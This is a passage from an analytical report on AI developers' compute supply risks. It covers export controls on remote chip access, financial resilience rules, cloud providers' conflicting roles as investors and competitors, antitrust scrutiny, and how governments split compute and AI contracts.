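After that, growth would stop. A developer that had planned to triple its compute in a year might end the year with about half its target. Its existing chips would also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days. That is about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips, although many of those faults did not destroy the chip.

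A long halt would therefore damage training plans more than existing services, at least in the first year. Signing more cloud contracts would do little to reduce that damage. A developer could prepare by holding spare parts or by securing existing chips under contracts the supplier cannot cancel. SpaceXAI's right to end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice would matter much more in a halt than it does now, since nobody could order replacements.

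### Supply removed by law

A government can also cut off access to compute that is still running. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on commercial technology, did this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing restrictions.

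The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anthropic was using nearly 1,600 times the limit at the end of 2025.

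A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Small rentals at unconnected sites could still run some finished models but would be of little use for training a flagship model.

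According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the BIS rule on remote access also covers indirect access, such as renting through a middleman, and can cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. Exporters must ask who the data centre's customers and their owners are, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Using remote access to train or supply models for a restricted company also requires a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

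Legal risk is hard to judge from past practice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. A Chinese developer that followed that advice and signed with a data centre in each of five countries would now face the same restriction at all five.

Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

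Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months, but Reuters' sources say in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) that the company expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. One source estimates that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

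These are worst-case estimates from unnamed sources. American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and the same sources say this has slowed Moonshot too. A delay in 2027 would therefore not by itself show how much the lost compute mattered.

Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe. A new supplier there would also need a licence if it used covered chips and exceeded the limit, so adding one would not remove the legal risk. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors for training, which would diversify its supply beyond the covered chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training, but that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Triolo expects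 it to become clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs.

### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

Financial regulators have worked on a similar problem for longer, because many banks rely on the same few cloud companies. In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must show regulators that it can keep its important services running, or restore them in time, under severe but plausible disruption.

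Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors decide which suppliers to financial firms are critical. They consider how many important firms depend on a supplier, for which functions, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The act also requires a bank to check, before signing a contract for an important function, whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on others closely connected to that supplier.

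Neither system requires a bank to have two suppliers for everything. British rules require the bank to set an impact tolerance for services such as card payments, which is the longest or most severe disruption it can accept, and then test whether it can stay within that limit. A second cloud supplier may help it do so, but so may a simpler system or staff working by telephone.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that financial firms should treat AI in the same way. Most AI regulation deals with whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A bank could meet those requirements and still be unable to operate if its only model supplier failed. Resilience rules already apply to AI that supports a financial service, so Shelby does not propose new law, but thinks many firms fail to apply the existing rules. As of July 2026, Britain was expected to designate major AI and cloud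 companies but had not yet done so.

Shelby sorts each use of AI by how important it is and by what would happen without it. A use is substitutable if another model could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if the service would stop. A bank's customer-service chatbot is degradable while the bank still has enough trained staff to answer the telephones. It becomes irreducible if the bank dismisses them, even if the written plan says that staff will take over. Shelby therefore counts a fallback only if the firm pays for it and practises using it.

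Shelby would also extend impact tolerances to cover correctness, because a model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 made its models' answers worse while the servers stayed up, so a test for outages would not have detected them.

The same categories apply to a developer's compute. Serving customers is substitutable if the model already runs on another supplier's chips, and research is mostly degradable because it can wait. A training run that needs one very large cluster is close to irreducible until it ends. A developer might therefore run a stress test that simulates losing its largest supplier for 30 days, to see which services it could still provide. No financial rule requires a developer to run that test for its own protection, although designation could lead to a similar requirement for services that banks use.

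Shelby's framework is a proposal with invented examples, and nobody has yet shown that firms using it have shorter interruptions. Shelby acknowledges that one firm cannot see which dependencies it shares with the rest of its industry. A hundred banks might each name OpenAI as the fallback for Anthropic. Each plan would look sound on its own, but if all the banks switched at once, OpenAI might not have the compute to serve them.

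### When no substitute is for sale

The main objection to relying on a second supplier for compute is that it may have little to spare when the first one fails, and recent experience gives this some support. TSMC has at times been unable to make all the chips that buyers wanted, which left Anthropic short. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", many of which own data centres or design chips. Large customers have also reserved much of the future supply of memory. A developer that began looking for a replacement only when its supplier failed would probably find little compute, and would pay heavily for it.

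The market is tighter for some buyers than for others, however. After the American rule took effect, data centres in Asia had more capacity than customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Unlike a war over Taiwan, the rule freed capacity for other buyers by taking it away from Chinese companies. An American developer could rent some of that capacity if the chips suited its software and it was satisfied with the site's security.

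The objection also applies less to capacity that a developer already has under contract. Anthropic can in effect use its research and training compute as a large reserve without finding a seller, provided its models already run on those chips.

Developers are reluctant to divert compute from training to serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that when demand exceeded supply in the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited its customers' use at peak hours and scheduled training around those hours, but did not give up training to serve everyone. It might well pause training in a short outage, since a few hours would delay a training run only slightly. In a shortage that lasted months, stopping research would mean falling behind its rivals.

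Buying a larger reserve in advance is expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because a developer that does so could go bankrupt if demand is lower than expected. A developer with thin margins can therefore justify spare capacity for an outage of hours or days much more easily than for a year-long halt.

Customers may be able to work around a compute shortage even when their developer cannot. When Anthropic introduced its peak-hour limits, OpenAI said it would double its own. A business whose software worked with both companies' models could have moved some of its work to OpenAI that day, without either developer adding chips.

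## Compute suppliers that are also investors and competitors

A developer that loses a compute supplier may have to buy from a competitor instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models. They also sell compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, own shares in at least one of them and resell the two developers' models to businesses. Nvidia, whose chips most of these clouds use, has invested in both developers.

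### Who owns, resells and competes with what

| Supplier | Holding in Anthropic | Holding in OpenAI | Models it resells | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7 per cent | up to $50 billion agreed in February 2026 | Claude and some of OpenAI's | Nova |
| Google | 13.7 per cent | none known | Claude | Gemini |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | about 27 per cent in October 2025 | Claude and OpenAI's | MAI |
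| Nvidia | up to $10 billion agreed in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing | $30 billion agreed in February 2026 | neither on a large scale | Nemotron |

The percentages for Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* and describe its shares after the November 2026 listing. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, while the founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12 per cent and Google's limits its stake to 14.99 per cent, but each company can waive its own limit. Amazon now holds more than 12 per cent, so either it has waived its limit or shares are counted differently for the limit.

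Neither company can therefore outvote Anthropic's founders. Their influence comes from the compute they supply and the customers they bring. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon's and Google's platforms, up from 11 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. Businesses buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in these fees in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales through the platforms.

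Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud platform's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic defends the method by saying that it sets the prices and delivers the service. Subtracting the fees from revenue would lower the cloud platforms' share of 2025 sales only from 47 to about 43 per cent, so Anthropic depends on the platforms under either method.

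The cut that Amazon, Google and Microsoft take of Anthropic's sales through their clouds has probably risen, though Anthropic hasn't published it. Those sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of the $16.3 billion reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the three clouds, grew much faster than the sales, rising by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. If all the fees went to the clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of sales. For their cut to have stayed at 16 cents, other partners would have had to receive more than half of the fees.

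The cloud companies also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that customers owed it. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay in collecting this money could hurt its cash flow.

Anthropic presents the arrangement mainly as an advantage, because the cloud providers' sales teams reach more customers than it could alone. But it also told investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute".

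### How a supplier could hold back a rival

Economists call it foreclosure when a company controls something its rivals need and uses that control to weaken them. A cloud company could do this to an AI developer by charging the developer more, delaying its access to computing capacity, or using its commercial data.

Price is the simplest of these. A long contract probably fixes much of the price of compute the developer has already ordered, so the risk of an increase is greatest for renewals and extra capacity, which a fast-growing developer always needs. The supplier could also take a larger cut of the sales it brings in. Either change would raise the developer's costs, and the supplier could then price its own models below the developer's.

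Delaying delivery may do more damage. A cloud company could install new chips for its own researchers first and tell the developer that construction is late. Anthropic's growth depends on capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, so losing a few months would reduce its sales the following year. The developer would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate, because late power connections and chip shortages cause the same delays. A supplier could also deliver everything the contract requires and refuse to sell more.

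A sudden rise in a developer's orders for training compute may reveal to its cloud supplier that a new model is coming. If the supplier also resells the developer's current model, it can see which customers buy it and at what discount. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that these partnerships gave the cloud companies access to information such as their partners' finances, customer usage and confidential work on chip design. A cloud company could use such information to offer its own model, at a slightly lower price, to the customers most likely to switch.

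A cloud company profits from withholding compute from a developer only if it gains more from customers who switch to its own models than it loses on the developer's business. Suppose the compute would have earned the cloud company $20 million in profit, and the developer $30 million in profit on $100 million in sales. By withholding it, the cloud company loses its $20 million. If a quarter of the developer's sales would have gone through its platform at a 16 per cent fee, it loses another $4 million. If it also owns 14 per cent of the developer, its share of the developer's lost profit is about $4 million, which brings its total loss to about $28 million. If it makes $40 million in profit per $100 million in sales of its own models, about 70 per cent of the developer's lost sales would have to move to it for it to break even. That is unlikely while customers can choose among several other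 developers.

But in a shortage, the cloud company can sell the withheld compute to another customer at the same price. It loses only the fees and the share of profit, about $8 million, and breaks even if 20 per cent of the lost sales move to its models. Lost revenue is usually the main deterrent to withholding compute, and it is weakest when compute is scarce and the developer has no other supplier.

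Contract terms help protect capacity that a developer has already ordered, but they do not oblige the supplier to sell more. If Amazon or Google deliberately failed to deliver, Anthropic could cancel, and the supplier would lose more than $100 billion of future revenue. Other customers might also hesitate to sign a ten-year contract with a supplier known for using its leverage against customers.

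A supplier that owns shares in a developer loses more money by harming it, but also has less reason to compete with it. Amazon's stake entitles it to roughly 15 cents of each dollar of profit that Anthropic makes, so Amazon recovers part of its loss when a customer leaves its Nova models for Claude. This protects Anthropic, but customers may pay more if Amazon competes less on price.

### Whether it has happened

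No competition authority has publicly found that a compute supplier foreclosed OpenAI or Anthropic. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed. That is consistent with foreclosure, but a supplier with too few chips would do the same. Google reserves about half of its AI compute for uses outside its cloud business, but it has agreed to supply Anthropic with far more compute than most companies buy.

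Ordinary business software provides better evidence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charges more for its software when customers run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on its own (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). This shows that a cloud company may use its control of one product to weaken rivals in another market, but Microsoft has no large shareholding in Amazon or Google that would give it a reason to hold back.

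AI developers have also cut off rivals. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes coding software, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. A cloud company could likewise cite competition and scarce compute as reasons for refusing Anthropic more chips.

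### Money that comes back as compute purchases

In supplier finance, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. The capacity uses Nvidia's chips, so both investors would get some of their money back as sales.

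Earlier deals had stricter terms. Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic* reported that when Amazon first invested in 2023, Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud and buy thousands of Amazon's chips. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, and called this "circular spending".

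Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on compute that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company has spent a net $6 billion for $10 billion of shares, and it reports $10 billion of revenue. That revenue reflects the developer's demand for compute and doesn't show whether anyone will pay for the developer's products.

Suppliers' investments in an AI developer now rarely cover what it must spend with them. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic so far at about $18 billion and Google's at about $23 billion. These sums are only about a sixth of the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon and a fifth of the minimum it must spend with Google. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more and Google $20 billion, both with conditions, but even then each company's investment would be less than 40 per cent of the minimum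 Anthropic must spend with it. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, other investors and lenders. When Anthropic listed, seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and TSMC, bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public offering, about a quarter of what it raised.

Supplier finance pays for capacity that might otherwise be built later or not at all. OpenAI had little revenue when Microsoft first invested in 2019, and few banks would have lent it enough for a large cluster. A cloud company can more easily take that risk because it understands the equipment and can rent it to somebody else if the developer fails.

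Buyer and supplier may fail together. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, a supplier that has invested in its customer loses compute sales, resale fees and the value of its stake at the same time, and it may still owe money on data centres it built for that customer. In the formula for joint failure, supplier finance raises the correlation ρ between the developer and each of its investors, and between suppliers that have invested in the same developer.

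The sums are now large enough to matter even to Amazon. Amazon's stake was worth about $214 billion during Anthropic's first day of trading, when the shares were at $111.50. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the largest listings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year. A fall of that size would cut the value of Amazon's stake by $107 billion, nearly as much as the minimum Anthropic must pay it by 2036. Amazon would survive this because it paid far less for its shares, but its investors might become less willing to fund new data centres.

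Ya Libnan reports that investors are also worried about the debt that companies are taking on to build data centres, and the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks. The debt is more dangerous than the cross-shareholdings because a data-centre company that borrowed to build for a developer must keep paying its lenders, while a developer that raised money by selling shares doesn't have to repay it. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their equipment, then lost both the loans and future sales when those customers failed.

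Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). But Moerdler expects smaller suppliers that mainly rent out compute to come under more pressure if the shortage eases, because they depend on expensive financing and steady demand.

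### When the supplier depends on the developer

OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts in January 2026, and probably for a larger share of Oracle's. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion at the end of November 2025. If that included all of OpenAI's contract of about $300 billion, OpenAI's share was 57 per cent. The HHI can also measure how concentrated a seller's customers are, and OpenAI alone would put the HHI of Oracle's backlog at about 3,300.

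This gives OpenAI considerable bargaining power. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres that few other customers could fill. If OpenAI asked to pay later or take less capacity, Oracle might agree rather than enforce the contract against a customer that could not pay. Microsoft is better able to rely on profits from its other businesses, but if OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose money on its OpenAI shares as well as lose sales.

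The supplier's dependence on the developer also makes foreclosure less likely, since a supplier that needs one customer for half its future orders has little reason to delay that customer's chips. But the supplier may favour that customer over smaller ones. The FTC's staff raised a similar concern, that a cloud company might help its partner by limiting other developers' access to compute.

### What competition authorities found and did

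The FTC's January 2025 report is still the most detailed official account of the partnerships. Besides the spending commitments and shared data, FTC staff found that some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment and a chance to influence the developer through board seats or consultation rights. The staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law. The documents they used ended in September 2024, before most of the contracts and investments described here.

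The commissioners disagreed about how to interpret the findings. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair that month, dissented in part and stressed AI's promise for economic growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, Squire Patton Boggs nevertheless read the Republican commissioners' statements as support for enforcement against large technology companies.

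The FTC has since focused on Microsoft. In February 2026, Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices* relayed a Bloomberg report that the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors about Microsoft's licensing terms and its bundling of AI with other software. The investigation began in late 2024. According to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, about a third of the questions the FTC sent Microsoft at that time concerned AI, including whether its investment in OpenAI had led it to drop competing projects. If it had, customers would have one fewer model to choose from, which would be a harm from cross-shareholding rather than from foreclosure.

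*2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) reports that new details of the FTC's investigation emerged in June, but the agency had announced no case by early December. The FTC's other inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed in September, is about risks to consumers, not the cloud partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

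The US Justice Department is investigating Nvidia over a $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs chips for running finished models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and most of its engineers, but did not buy the company, so the deal avoided an automatic merger review. Nvidia says Groq remains independent. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* cites two people who expect the department might fine Nvidia if it found a violation, but probably wouldn't undo the deal. The case could matter to developers because Groq was one of the few independent alternatives to Nvidia for running finished models.

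In Britain, the CMA examined all three partnerships as possible mergers and took no action. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell outside its powers because Anthropic's British business was too small. Two months later it decided that Google had not gained material influence, the lowest level of control that British merger law covers, over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

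In these decisions, the CMA did not rule that the partnerships were good for competition, and both stakes in Anthropic have grown since. The CMA's guidance allows it to examine any shareholding of 15 per cent or more for material influence. Google's stake is limited to 14.99 per cent, just below that threshold, and Google can also argue that shares without votes do not give it material influence.

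The CMA went further in its investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* reports the findings that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 per cent of the British market and that customers very rarely switched. If Amazon and Microsoft each had 40 per cent and Google had 10 per cent, as Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports for Google, the HHI would be about 3,300, more than twice the worldwide figure for cloud services. The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on their conduct.

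The CMA's board chose not to do so. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary steps from Amazon and Microsoft to cut their fees for moving data out and make their clouds work better together. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the CMA found the fees had fallen but wanted further changes.

The CMA is taking a harder line on Microsoft's business software, which it proposed in October to designate. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that designation would also let the CMA act on the higher prices for running that software on rival clouds. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

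The European Commission may be the first to impose binding rules. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission considers AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two people who expected the Commission to confirm the designation within weeks. It had not done so by early December, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. If designated, the companies would have six months to comply.

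Most of these measures would help ordinary cloud customers more than frontier developers. For Anthropic, a fee for moving data is a small obstacle compared with a ten-year minimum-spend commitment and software tuned to one family of chips. The European limits on self-preferencing could matter more, because they might restrict how far a cloud company can promote its own models over Claude.

### The arguments over intervention

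Supporters of intervention argue that authorities who wait for proof of harm will act too late. The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Nvidia "effectively controls which companies can compete in AI", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. That overstates Nvidia's position, since Anthropic does much of its work on Google's and Amazon's chips, but it is more accurate for a developer that can write software for only one kind of chip. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *Why the CMA must act now on cloud* reports that the chair of the cloud inquiry left the CMA early, reportedly out of frustration at its slow progress.

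The opposing view is that several rich companies are competing to serve the same few developers, which is what competition authorities want. OpenAI once had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft but now has contracts with several of Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft sells Claude even though it owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft make similar arguments against the European designation. According to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*, Amazon thinks the designation could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft says the Commission has overlooked Google's growth. In *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), Steptoe praises the British settlement as pragmatic but criticises the decision to open another investigation.

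OpenAI's experience is good evidence for this view, but it doesn't prove that developers can do without regulators. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in January 2025, while both the FTC and the CMA were examining the partnership, so their scrutiny may have helped. OpenAI also had other suppliers eager for its business. A start-up that needs a few thousand chips has much less to offer suppliers, and none of them owns a stake in it that would lose value if the chips arrived late.

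Forcing the cloud companies to sell their shares would be a poor remedy. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were worth about $412 billion on its first day of trading, and selling them would remove one of the few reasons those companies have to treat Anthropic well. Barring a cloud company's model developers from seeing its customers' commercial data would be cheaper and would address the conflict more directly.

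Delays are harder to regulate because only the supplier knows who was next in line for its chips. An authority could require the supplier to record when it promised and delivered capacity to its own researchers and to outside developers, and let an auditor compare the records for the two groups.

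## How governments divide their contracts

Governments also buy computing power, AI models and evaluation, and they usually publish the rule they use to divide a contract. Their purchases therefore give some idea of how these rules work when real suppliers respond to them. Governments are less open about which suppliers then get the work.

### US defence cloud computing

In October 2019 the US Department of Defense awarded the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft alone to provide cloud computing for the whole military. The department had argued that one cloud would be easier to secure and that holding a competition for every order would take too long.

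Amazon sued, and in February 2020 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop work until the court decided the case. Fortune (2021) reports that companies had fought over the contract from the start. The U.S. Department of Defense cancelled it in July 2021, after 20 months in which the armed forces had got almost nothing from it. The department said that its needs had changed and that its users now wanted several clouds. The lawsuit probably mattered at least as much. A single award encourages low bids, but it also gives the losers a reason to sue.

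The department at first expected to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon, but it eventually chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The new contract, known as JWCC, is a framework under which military offices place separate orders with any of the four. CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract* gives a ceiling of $9 billion and notes that the department committed no money at the start beyond what it would later order. According to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*, each company was guaranteed only $100,000, which puts the four guarantees together at less than 0.005 per cent of the ceiling.

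The department first gave all four companies similar work, with test orders that ExecutiveBiz reports were about $3.8 million each. Once offices began ordering services they needed, the work was spread less evenly. MeriTalk describes four early orders, two to Amazon and two to Microsoft, all placed without competition. An office whose software already runs on Amazon's cloud has little reason to ask Oracle for a bid.

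Offices placed nearly four dozen orders worth more than $600 million in the first 15 months, but Fierce Network could not determine which company had received the most. Sweetspot's *JWCC*, a page from a commercial tracker of federal contracts, counts 190 orders and $743.9 million committed so far, about 8 per cent of the ceiling. Neither source breaks the spending down by supplier, so its HHI could be anywhere from 2,500, if the four suppliers had equal shares, to nearly 10,000, if one had almost all of it.

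The Navy has made more effort than most to use all four companies. Its cloud office announced orders with each, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. ExecutiveBiz reports that the Navy did this to get lower prices, a wider choice of services and fewer single points of failure. In December 2025 the Navy held competitions for orders that went to Google and Oracle, the two companies missing from MeriTalk's early list. Those orders paid for "landing zones", which are secure, ready-made accounts that a Navy office can move its software into. An office can switch to a supplier much faster if such an account already exists.

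Officials have discussed a successor called JWCC Next for several years. JWCC itself allows work until 8 June 2028, according to GovConWire (2022).

### India's shared compute

The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission gives start-ups, researchers and public bodies cheap access to accelerators. The government approves suppliers, fixes a price for each type of chip and pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill, but it does not buy the chips itself.

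To enter the tender, a supplier had to offer at least 1,000 compute units within six months, according to NDTV. Each unit needed a speed of only 15 trillion operations per second, far below an H100's, so a small company would find the number of units harder to meet than the speed. More than 50 companies attended a meeting about the tender, and Digital India Corporation reports that 19 bid. The ten that reached the price stage ranged from Jio and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, to little-known resellers.

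According to NeGD (2025), the government's digital agency, the scheme admitted the lowest bidder for each type of chip, and then any other bidder willing to match that price. In the earlier example with suppliers A, B and C, this rule would require B and C to sell at A's price of 1.00. If they agreed, the buyer would pay 100 for its 100 units, less than under any of the other rules. If they left because their costs were too high, the buyer would be 20 units short.

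Some of India's suppliers withdrew capacity. The ten companies first offered 18,693 chips, according to CIO Insider, and had until 14 February 2025 to match the lowest prices. In March the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that it had 14,517 chips at those prices, 22 per cent fewer than first offered. The total was still well above its target of 10,000.

Prices averaged ₹115.85 per chip-hour, 42 per cent below market rates, according to an earlier answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025). With the full subsidy, a user would pay about ₹70, or roughly 80 US cents. The average includes old and weak chips, so an hour on a new chip costs more.

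A matching rule can discourage low bids, because a company can bid high, wait to see the lowest price and then accept it. India's scheme counters this by sending every request for a type of chip to the lowest bidder until that company has none left. Communications Today reports that a supplier must also connect its chips to the scheme's website before it can receive work. By late April 2025 only three had done so: Yotta with 9,216 chips, E2E Networks with 1,353 and NxtGen with 1,088.

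Yotta therefore had 79 per cent of the connected chips, and the HHI was about 6,470. In the example, buying from the cheapest supplier first gave a similar HHI of 6,800. These figures describe capacity rather than use. Communications Today calls Yotta a lowest bidder, while Convergence Now ranks it second-lowest, behind the two smaller companies. Both could be right, because bids were ranked separately for each type of chip. Even if it ranked second, Yotta would have received most of the large orders, because an order for 2,000 chips of one type would have used up the supply of either smaller company.

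At first the scheme mostly provided access to existing chips. Bidders had installed 14,461 of the 18,693 before the government approved any bidder. India's Press Information Bureau reported a total of 34,333 chips in May 2025, after a second round with seven bidders. A third round added 3,850, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*.

India has fewer independent sources of compute than it has bidders. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that in the second round Vensysco and Locuz were both working with Amazon, Ishan Infotech with Oracle, and Netmagic with Google. A small Indian company may sell the service while a hyperscaler provides some or all of the compute.

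The scheme also places far more risk on suppliers than Anthropic's contracts do. IndiaAI pays only for what users consume, and it reopens prices every quarter, according to Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. Earlier suppliers have to match any lower price a new bidder offers. ICAI reports that prices for similar chips fell by ₹4 to ₹1,234 an hour between the first two rounds. Users gain while chips are getting cheaper, but a company that borrowed to buy chips, expecting the old price, has to absorb the loss, which larger suppliers can do more easily.

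### The Pentagon's four AI developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. If spending under all four had reached the ceiling, its HHI would have been 2,500.

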